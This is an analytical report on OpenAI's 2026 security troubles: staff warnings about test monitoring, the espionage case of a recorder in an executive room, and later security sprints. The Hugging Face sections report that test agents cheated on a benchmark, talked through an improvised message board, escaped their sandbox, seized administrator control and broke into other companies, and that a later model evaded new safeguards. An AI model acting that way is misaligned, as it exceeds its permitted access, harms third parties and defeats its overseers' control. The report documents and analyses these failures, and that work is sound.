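Hacktron's report left no such doubt, because OpenAI could find the change request in its own repository. Hacktron's team also knew people at the company. A researcher reporting a less obvious flaw without contacts there could have waited much longer for a reply from the same programme, so the 14-hour fix doesn't refute the complaints in the Times.

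OpenAI has fixed other reported flaws before they became public. The security company Check Point found a way to leak users' conversations from ChatGPT, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 February 2026, more than a month before Check Point published. Zenity Labs found that a single deceptive link could set up a rogue AI agent inside a customer's organisation, and OpenAI had fixed that by 8 June. Both are established security companies, which probably helped them get OpenAI's attention. The Hacker News, which reported both cases, does not say how OpenAI first responded or how long the fixes took, the two things the researchers in the Times complained about.

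## Emails about model testing before the Hugging Face incident

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September 2026.

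This is the best documented staff warning of 2026 because Times reporters saw the emails themselves and did not have to rely on memories that hindsight could have coloured. The Times published only a paraphrase, though, and did not date the emails or name the executives who replied. The claim that nothing changed comes from the two employees, who may not have known about every measure OpenAI took.

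The Times's paraphrase is also ambiguous. It mentions monitoring during testing and then gives two aims, "to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models". Of two Chinese versions of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) treats these as aims of the monitoring, while 杨 treats them as aims of the tests. "Secure" could also mean either stopping a model from doing damage or stopping somebody from stealing it. Only the first meaning would make the emails a warning about what happened in July.

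According to the fuller text in 凤凰网, the emails were part of a longer series of complaints. The two employees said that staff had raised problems with testing for months, including weak monitoring, and that each time OpenAI either ignored them or acted too slowly. In other messages that the Times saw, staff asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security also had flaws.

Some outsiders got a similar reception. Hacktron's researchers thanked OpenAI in their public write-up, but told the Times that the company had at first objected to their methods. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, disparaged them in a shared Slack channel and later apologised.

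### What the models did in July

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a 37-page technical report. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. It had lowered its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

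OpenAI ran many copies of these models as agents. The test environment should have kept the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but it did neither. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

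No person told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to cheat on the test, partly because some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the test scored them, because they believed it would check whether they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

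Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used an exposed account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

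OpenAI took several days to realise that its models were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its test, and it said so publicly the next day.

### Whether the emails foresaw the failure

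OpenAI's account supports what the employees said about monitoring. The company uses programs that read a model's written reasoning while the model works and flag signs of misconduct, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. Before July, it used this method on many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests in which the incident occurred. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

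After the incident, OpenAI tuned its current monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the version it could have switched on in the spring might have caught less.

The other causes OpenAI gave match the reported emails less well:

| Cause, in OpenAI's account | What staff reportedly raised |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning monitors did not run on these tests | A close match: the employees said OpenAI was not properly monitoring models during testing |
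| The tests ran without the protections that customers' models have | Possibly covered by the worry about "securing" the models |
| A software service inside the test environment had unknown flaws | Staff asked about flaws in different software, which managed everyday security |
| The models had learned to cheat, to persist with impossible tasks, to communicate without permission and to adopt one another's goals | No published sign that the emails mentioned this |
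| Staff did not pass early warning signs to the right people | Not a reported subject of the emails, though the employees' complaint about being ignored is similar |

The employees seem to have identified a real weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, but nobody has reported that their emails said a model might escape and attack another company. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) calls the outcome exactly the nightmare he had warned about, says management should be replaced, and expects the Times's headline to be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues. His title is accurate if it means that OpenAI knew about the gap in its monitoring, but nobody has shown that the emails warned of such an attack.

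The executives' reply also doesn't quite fit the July incident, because they said the tests had to keep to release dates, and the model that did most of the damage had none. The emails may have been about GPT-5.6 Sol or some other product. A monitoring system built for that product's tests might well have covered the research model too, since both took the same test, but that depends on how OpenAI would have set it up.

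The dates of the emails would help show what the two employees were criticising. OpenAI began training the research model in May and June, and its agents' first known message to one another was on 12 May. If the employees wrote before then, they were criticising OpenAI's general practice. If they wrote in late May, they may have meant something more specific, because an internal team had just seen an agent using the improvised message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. It is not publicly known whether the two employees belonged to that team or had heard about what it saw.

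### Warnings that reached staff during the tests

OpenAI had three chances to act on its monitoring before the attack. The first was the sighting in late May, and the second came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.

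The third chance came on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked that service offline. This time responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though responders had found it eight days earlier.

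The people on call in June had an alert and a largely correct explanation for it, but they let the test continue. This weakens the case that better monitoring alone would have prevented the incident. They may have reasoned that a test of hacking ability would naturally produce something that looked like hacking, which would be an understandable mistake. This is only a guess, because OpenAI hasn't explained their decision. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, complains that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That is a serious omission, particularly for the decision of 27 June.

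It also means that nobody outside OpenAI can say whether release dates influenced the decisions in June and July. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read a great deal of what the agents wrote, but they couldn't settle the question either, because the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. It writes in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that they "could have". It was still reviewing how its staff had handled those signals when it published both documents.

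### OpenAI's response and the incidents of September

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It paused one stage of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also required reasoning monitors for tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the 27 June test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

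The monitoring requirement is close to what the two employees had reportedly wanted. OpenAI has also more or less conceded that its defences had not kept up with its models. In the technical report, it says that the old controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time" and that it had to strengthen some of them after seeing what the models could do.

According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives in July and requested $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, along with the details of the hack. The August reports included many of those details.

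In late September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. The company paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

By then the Times had counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into organisations or tried to. The targets included US government websites. A separate report by a group of engineers and researchers, published on 25 September, added details about what happened in July, including an attempt by OpenAI's agents to send messages to Anthropic's Claude. Employees told the newspaper to expect more disclosures because OpenAI was still reviewing what its new models had done during tests.

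Giving up a release is a sacrifice, and it is the opposite of what executives reportedly told the two employees. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities had shifted by late September, though we can infer little from it about what they were in the spring. Earlier that month, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described the need to defend against other AI systems as the best argument for training smarter models quickly, but he called "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes. Defense is a more serious reason for speed than a launch date, but it would hardly justify skipping the monitoring, because a company that wants AI to defend other people's networks first has to keep it from attacking them.

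### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had resigned by early October. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one release to the next, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He wanted rigour like that of nuclear plants, and blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. He repeated that the "culture is broken" in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

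Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's main argument, that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach.

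The breach is a slightly awkward example of iterative deployment, since OpenAI had never deployed the model mainly responsible, but it fits his broader point about trial and error very well. In early July OpenAI found a break-in, repaired the flaws it could see and restarted the test, and the agents found another way out almost at once. Repairing flaws one at a time works much better against agents that are slow to find the next one.

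Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he arrived in about spring 2023 and can't confirm warnings from before ChatGPT's launch. No public evidence shows that he wrote or saw the 2026 emails. But his job let him watch a series of launches from inside the company, so he is a better witness to how rushed they were than most of OpenAI's critics.

### How this differs from the November report

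The employees in the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne feared that spies or competitors would get into OpenAI and steal its secrets. The two people who wrote the emails were worried about the models, and the July incident did start inside OpenAI and spread outside it. These risks need different safeguards, because fingerprint readers and background checks would not have stopped the agents, and even a perfectly sealed test environment would not stop an engineer from copying a design document.

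The alleged reason is nearly the same in both cases. Reuters' sources inferred from management's behavior that it cared more about keeping up with rivals, while the two employees got a written answer about release dates. The Times's account doesn't say that the executives mentioned competitors, although competitors presumably have a large influence on when OpenAI wants to release a model.

Some of the same controls would help both to keep intruders out and to keep models contained. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single login to an internal software service, and the agents used that login to start their message board and later to gain administrator control. Separate logins with narrower permissions, as least privilege requires, would have hindered both the agents and a human intruder. Three of Reuters' sources also complained that security reviews of testing tools were irregular.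 A badly configured tool can give a spy access or allow a model to escape.

The people who noticed the agents' behaviour in May, and the two who complained about monitoring, could do so only because they could see how the tests worked. If OpenAI restricts that knowledge to fewer people to keep it from spies, fewer people will be able to notice the next problem.

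## The recording device in the executive conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. Four days later the US Department of Justice announced a charge against him of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), and no court has convicted him.

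Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national who became a legal US resident in 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had no authority to enter the room, which executives used for leadership meetings and for briefing government officials and business partners.

### The device and how OpenAI traced it

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the FBI agent's affidavit. The recorder was a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper. Anyone can buy the board, so if it was a "sophisticated recording device", as OpenAI called it, the sophistication was in the software.

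The recorder drew power from the television's USB port, so it had no battery to run out. Prosecutors say Alfozan set up the device so that it would not show in the television's settings. That would work if it drew power but sent no data, since USB plugs carry the two on separate wires. Uncompressed speech recorded at ordinary quality takes up about 115 megabytes an hour, so a 32-gigabyte card would hold more than 11 days of it.

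OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device on about 28 September. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan nearby that day from 2:18 pm to 6:30 pm. They also recorded him near the room on other days in September. Gioino counts ten days in all, while ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) mentions about half a dozen occasions. These sightings alone prove little, because employees have many reasons to walk around their office.

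After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Prosecutors say he was checking on the recorder. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says the footage shows him planting it, which can't be right, because staff had found it five days earlier.

The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board, which they removed. He collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of "stolen" items that included about $500 in cash, AirPods and sunglasses, but not the recording board.

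The chatbot records look like stronger evidence than the footage. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account linked to Alfozan's wife asked a chatbot for help building a continuous audio recorder, listening to it live and encrypting its memory card. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the prompts of 27 and 28 September included the hidden device's MAC address, which identifies a particular piece of hardware. If that is right, the person typing had access to the device before OpenAI's staff found it.

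It is harder to show who typed the prompts. Prosecutors say the account shared technical identifiers with Alfozan's own chatbot account and that the prompts referred to that account. They haven't charged his wife. William Pernik, who was Alfozan's lawyer in October, said the allegations seemed out of character and that the defence would investigate "who was responsible".

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and work out where it came from, but it hasn't explained how. The court papers don't name the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could have searched its customers' conversations for details found on the device, which would explain how it identified someone so quickly. This is a guess, and the method would not work against someone who used another company's chatbot.

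### The charge and the crimes outside it

The charge falls under the federal Wiretap Act and carries up to five years in prison. The law covers attempts, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the recorder captured any speech. That helps them because, according to the affidavit Gioino describes, OpenAI copied the memory card but nobody could recover or decrypt any of its files.

Other charges could follow. In a memo filed in October, the Justice Department said that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges". EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported on 24 October that investigators were considering whether he had planned to share company information with Saudi officials. These offences need proof of much more than a hidden microphone:

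| Offence | What prosecutors would have to prove, roughly | Status in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret recording | He deliberately used a device, or tried to, to pick up conversations the speakers reasonably thought were private | Charged; he pleaded not guilty |
| Theft of trade secrets | He took a trade secret, or tried to, for the benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing this would harm the owner | Not charged |
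| Economic espionage | He took a trade secret, or tried to, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | Not charged; under consideration in October, according to EconoTimes |
| Acting as a foreign agent | He worked in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the authorities | Not charged |

In the Justice Department's announcement, Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, described the case in broader terms than the charge, speaking of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology". But prosecutors did not explain in the complaint what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings, and in the announcement the department did not accuse any government of involvement.

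### The Saudi contacts and the dispute over bail

Most of the allegations about Saudi Arabia come from the October memo, in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail until trial. They said he had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the day the camera filmed him. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the royal repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. When the royal wrote in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did, he answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also said he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

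Alfozan was due to start parental leave on 12 October and had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for that day. Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, which listed an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. After his arrest, his wife left the country on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

Much of this also fits an engineer planning to move home for a new job. Saudi Arabia is trying to build an AI industry, and it is legal to recruit a Saudi engineer from OpenAI. The messages are more worrying if he also bugged the executives, because he might then have been planning to take their conversations to his next employer. But in the messages made public, nobody asks for OpenAI's secrets or offers to supply them.

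Federal magistrate judge Alex Tse held a hearing on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had sent a letter offering to pay whatever bail the court set. Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and said it seemed "like a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bail works because the defendant, or someone close to them, loses money if the defendant flees, but a government that wants its citizen back might consider the money well spent. Tse ordered Alfozan held.

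In November, Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, or for the "speculation" that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete, and that Alfozan's resources and Saudi ties still made him a flight risk.

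On 24 November Tse granted the request. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding that the government didn't have one. He was describing the evidence prosecutors had shown him by that date. A bail hearing decides whether a defendant is likely to flee or endanger others, though some headlines presented the ruling as a judgment on whether Alfozan was a spy.

The judge set bail at $1 million. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Alfozan was to pay $500,000 and that three longtime friends guaranteed the rest. This arrangement avoids the objection to the consulate's offer because he and people he knows would bear the loss. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay at home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网.

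### Dozens of recordings

On 25 November, the day after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in jail. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), they said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, the latest from September 2026. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Investigators had also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had sorted by date and subject. Prosecutors wrote that the evidence strongly suggested he had "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend".

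This is the most serious allegation in the case, and it deserves some caution. Focal News is a small local outlet, and its article repeats the mistake about the 5 October footage. But the article quotes the motion directly, and KQED reported on the same motion. The defence has not yet had a chance to test the claim at trial.

If prosecutors are right, most of the recordings probably came from something other than the device behind the television. That device was in place for only about two days, and investigators could not recover any files from its card. He might have used an earlier recorder, a phone or a laptop. The chatbot prompts also mention a "third unit", but the public accounts describe only two boards. The third may never have existed, or it may have been somewhere else in the building.

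The claim is also hard to reconcile with the admission that Rizk described a week earlier. Investigators may have found the recordings during that week, or prosecutors may have had them already but lacked evidence that he meant to give them to anyone, which they would need for a charge of trade-secret theft. The court was due to hear the motion on the afternoon of 3 December.

Three questions remain open:

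- **What did the hidden device record?** OpenAI and the Justice Department said its contents were encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been". A fault in a homemade recorder could also leave files that nobody can read.
- **Who were the recordings for?** They could have been for a future employer, a government or Alfozan himself. Sorted transcripts would suggest that he meant to use the material, but not that he had a buyer.
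- **Did anything leave the building?** A card would normally have to be collected, but the prompts asked for "live listening", and this board can connect to Wi-Fi. If investigators found the transcripts at his home or in a personal account, some of the information had already left OpenAI's control. No report has established that he passed any of it on.

OpenAI's October statement does not settle the last question. The company said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This does not cover conversations, which are what a microphone records, or code he was entitled to read as an engineer.

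### The internal search tool

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan chose the room with help from an AI assistant that OpenAI provides to its staff. Between 17 August and 16 September he reportedly asked it about building addresses, which rooms could hold six or more people, and where "leadership and exec" meetings took place. He also asked where external partners usually met with OpenAI and what meetings a particular room had that day. A court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.

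Most of these questions would be unremarkable if a new employee asked them one at a time, but the answers together would show someone where to put a microphone. Before such tools existed, he would have had to gather this information from calendars, maps and colleagues, and a colleague might have wondered why he wanted it.

Least privilege would help here without disrupting much work. An engineer who needs a room has to know whether it is free, but not who is meeting in it, so the assistant could tell everyone outside the executives' offices only whether the room is free. Hiding code from engineers slows their work, but very few of them need to know where the leadership team meets.

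Such a limit would have made the preparation harder but probably wouldn't have prevented it. Alfozan worked at the company and could have watched who went into which room. If the assistant had refused, investigators might even have had less evidence, because its records of his questions are now part of the case against him.

OpenAI could also have looked for the pattern while it was happening. The last reported question came 12 days before the device was installed. An alert for repeated questions about executives' meetings would wrongly flag assistants and event planners, but the company could exclude those jobs. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anyone had noticed the questions before staff found the device, but the company had not answered when Fortune published the article.

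Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but a booking rule doesn't keep anyone out. Locking the door would have been a simpler precaution. OpenAI may have left the room open on 5 October to see who came back, so the footage doesn't prove that it was normally unlocked. Still, someone got in and planted the device in September, more than a year after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint checks around its offices.

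### Whether the case supports the staff warnings

Reuters opened its November report with the recorder and the former employees who were not surprised by it. The recorder is only loosely connected to their warnings, because the specific complaints Reuters described were about code, research documents and tools for testing models, and none was about meeting rooms. If OpenAI had split up its monorepo in 2022 and closed every research channel on Slack, a microphone behind the television would have worked just as well. Those measures might even have made planting one more tempting, since people who can't read about a secret project have more reason to listen in on it.

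The warnings make more sense as a general complaint about openness inside the company. An engineer could apparently find out where its leaders met by asking, much as other staff could read code for projects they didn't work on. OpenAI seems to have shared both kinds of information because doing so was convenient and most employees were trustworthy.

The case so far lends less support to the employees' fear of foreign governments. An insider may have recorded executives, but prosecutors haven't charged anyone with doing so for Saudi Arabia. Closer vetting might not have helped much, because a background check in July 2025 could not have turned up messages from 2026.

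OpenAI can fairly call the discovery a success. Its staff found a small, disguised device within about two days, and the arrest came nine days later. This response compares well with the one in 2023, when the company did not tell the FBI that its internal messages had been stolen. But OpenAI hasn't explained how its staff found the recorder. A routine search for hidden devices would be good evidence that its security programme works, whereas an employee coming across it while adjusting a television cable would mostly be evidence of luck. And if Alfozan really had made dozens of other recordings by then, OpenAI missed all of them.

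## OpenAI's security changes from August to November 2026

OpenAI began its largest known security effort in August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and outside researchers gained access to OpenAI's code. It assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws, then published the method for other companies to copy. In November it announced a second round with an outside firm, higher rewards for bug reports, and joint work with the researchers who had accessed the code. Nearly all of these measures make it harder for outsiders to break in. OpenAI has said much less about what its own staff may read, which was a large part of what Reuters' sources complained about.

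### The August sprint

Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, and one source said he moved a quarter of its "production engineers" to the work in August, according to AsiaOne. In *The Defender's Window*, an essay that OpenAI published on 17 August, Brockman admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks, but he did not mention the employees' warnings. He also worried that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a few months behind the best models at hacking. He thought this gave companies a short time to fix their flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

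OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives the fullest account of the sprint. The company declared an internal "code red" and brought together staff from security, research and Applied, its product division. They covered more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The page has no date, but OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, from 3 September, says the company had published its approach that week.

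Closing 53 issues in a day is impressive and also slightly awkward. The teams started by gathering existing findings into one backlog, so OpenAI probably knew about many of these issues already. If so, the first day mostly shows how much engineers could fix once managers told them to drop other work. OpenAI doesn't say how old the issues were. (Closing an issue can also mean deciding that it was never a real problem.)

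Reuters' source referred to production engineers, but OpenAI said 25% of its "product engineers" took part, EconoTimes reported in November. Production engineers usually keep live systems running, while product engineers build the things customers use. OpenAI's term is probably right, since the sprint drew on the product division and Sottiaux would have had authority over those engineers. The headcount is compatible with that term, because if a quarter of the product engineers were among some 250 people, OpenAI had at most about 1,000 of them.

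The wording also differs, which matters more. Reuters' source said Sottiaux "reassigned" the engineers, which could mean permanently. OpenAI said they took part in a sprint, which suggests they later returned to their usual work. Neither said how long the engineers stayed. No source states outright that the reassignment and the sprint were the same event, but the dates and the matching fraction make it very likely.

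OpenAI says the sprint "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". It doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a model launch counts as a critical business operation. This matters to employees who thought that releases always came first.

### How the process works

OpenAI calls the process that grew out of the sprint a "Defense Factory". AI agents do most of the routine work, while people set limits, handle unclear cases and review important changes. For example, suppose an internal website lets anyone see a colleague's expense claims by changing the number at the end of the page's address.

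First, agents make an inventory that links each system reachable from outside to its code and its owner. They build it from cloud records, configuration files and lists of who runs what. Without it, they might miss the expenses site because the team that built it no longer exists.

Next, agents search for flaws by reading the code alongside a description of what an attacker might want. They also look for ways to combine several small weaknesses into a serious one. In the example, an agent would notice that the site checks whether a visitor has logged in but not whether the claim belongs to that visitor. Reports from other sources, such as older security scans, are added to the agents' findings.

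The agents then try to confirm each suspected flaw by exploiting it. They run a copy of the site in an isolated environment, log in as one invented employee and request another's claims. OpenAI creates a new environment for each run and discards it afterwards, so that one test can't affect the next. The copies were hard to set up. A test can fail because the flaw isn't real or because the copy lacks a component, and the teams had to learn to tell which.

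Ranking the findings was also difficult. Codex rated each one against a written severity scale, but its early ratings were too broad and changed with the wording of its instructions. Staff recorded the priorities they thought were right and why, then tested later versions against those judgements. They also paused sending findings to engineers until the agents got better at recognising duplicates.

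Once a flaw has an owner, an agent writes a fix and tests that it removes the flaw without breaking the site. Codex wrote all the fixes in the sprint. A fix doesn't protect anyone until the company installs it on the machines that run the site, and OpenAI found that some fixes in the main code hadn't reached all of those machines. It hasn't said how many fixes. The last step is therefore to try the original attack again on the live system.

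OpenAI published five percentages from this work:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Findings that duplicated another finding | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced on a running system | 19.5% |
| False alarms remaining after that test | 0.81% |
| Assignments that the chosen team accepted | 90.6% |
| Fixes that engineers had to undo | 0.53% |

If all of these applied to a single batch of 1,000 findings, about 370 would be duplicates and 195 would be flaws that agents had reproduced, of which one or two would be false alarms. The other 435 or so are harder to interpret. Many were presumably mistakes, but some could be real flaws in systems that the agents couldn't run properly. (The true proportions may differ, because OpenAI began the live tests with selected services and doesn't say what each percentage is a share of.)

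The low false-alarm rate matters because engineers soon stop reading reports that are usually wrong. But a process with almost no false alarms could still miss most of the flaws, and none of the five figures measures how many were missed. Planting known flaws and counting how many the agents find would give an estimate, as would comparing the agents' list with what outside attackers discover later.

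The final retest also seems less finished than OpenAI suggests in its summary. In a table on the page, OpenAI says that "deployed fixes are independently retested", but in the detailed description it calls the tool for doing so a "proposed custom integration". OpenAI did expand its checks on installed fixes after a small trial, but it has not let the system reopen a case automatically when a check fails, because the fix may not have arrived yet.

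The process itself carries some risk, because an inventory of exposed systems, together with working attacks on unfixed flaws, would be extremely useful to a thief. The agents record what they learn, including maps of systems and evidence from investigations, in shared files called SECURITY.md. If those files are in the monorepo, everyone who can read the monorepo can read them. OpenAI's design includes access controls and monitoring of the agents, which it also needs because the agents are capable hacking models working inside its network, like the ones that escaped in July.

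### The November announcements

On 2 November OpenAI said it was planning a second sprint with Cathedral, a security firm. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Outsiders may well try things that employees wouldn't, since employees tend to share assumptions about which systems are safe. But the sprint isn't an audit, because OpenAI chose the firm and hasn't promised to publish the findings. In the announcement, made before the sprint had started, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example". OpenAI gave no start date, and there was no public sign of results by early December.

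At the same time, OpenAI raised its bug bounties. It sets a range of payments for each level of severity, and the midpoints of the medium, high and critical ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). EconoTimes described this as a more than fourfold increase for critical findings, but the increase for those findings alone could be larger or smaller than the average.

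A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a basic award of up to $30,000. The basic maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000. Headlines such as *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) are accurate about the general increase, but researchers can reach the new maximum of $172,000 only with bonuses.

The bonuses reward reliable demonstrations and researchers who report flaws regularly. They should help some of the researchers who said OpenAI ignored them at first, though the loyalty bonus favours people already established in the programme.

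OpenAI also promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days. That would leave out the $6,500 it paid Hacktron on 1 September for its report on the July break-in.

On 6 November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and services run by other companies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The task is well chosen, because the July break-in began at a forum that another company hosted. It is also the clearest case of OpenAI changing its practice in response to a particular failure.

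### Which complaints these measures address

Bug hunting finds places where a system fails to enforce a rule. If the rule lets every engineer read the monorepo, an agent that sees an engineer reading it hasn't found a bug. More bug hunting therefore wouldn't satisfy an employee who thinks the rule allows too much access.

| Complaint | What OpenAI has announced | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
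| Outsiders could get in with relative ease | The two sprints, larger bounties, work with Hacktron | Some of it, by attacking the public products under the bounty rules |
| OpenAI initially disregarded researchers who reported flaws | More money for well-demonstrated reports | Researchers will see how it treats them |
| Staff could read code for unrelated projects | Separate repositories for much of the most sensitive work | Nothing |
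| Research documents were within reach on GitHub and Slack | Restricted access to sensitive work | Nothing directly, though one of Reuters' sources agrees |
| Hundreds of engineers could have taken the models | Further control of access to model weights | Nothing |
| Tools for testing models lacked regular security reviews | Regular reviews | Nothing |
| OpenAI did not properly monitor models during tests | Required monitoring and more isolated test environments | Some of it, through OpenAI's incident reports |
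| A foreign agent could join the staff | Nothing new since the reports of closer vetting in 2025 | Nothing |
| Someone could bug a meeting room (an incident, not one of the warnings) | A camera in the room concerned | Its footage, in court papers |
| Management cared more about competitors than about security | A quarter of product engineers in the sprint, and a cancelled release | The release, and partly the staffing |

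OpenAI's most substantial public remedy is for the complaint about outsiders. Its remedy for the complaint about monitoring is also detailed, but a model got past the new safeguards in September, so the first version was not enough.

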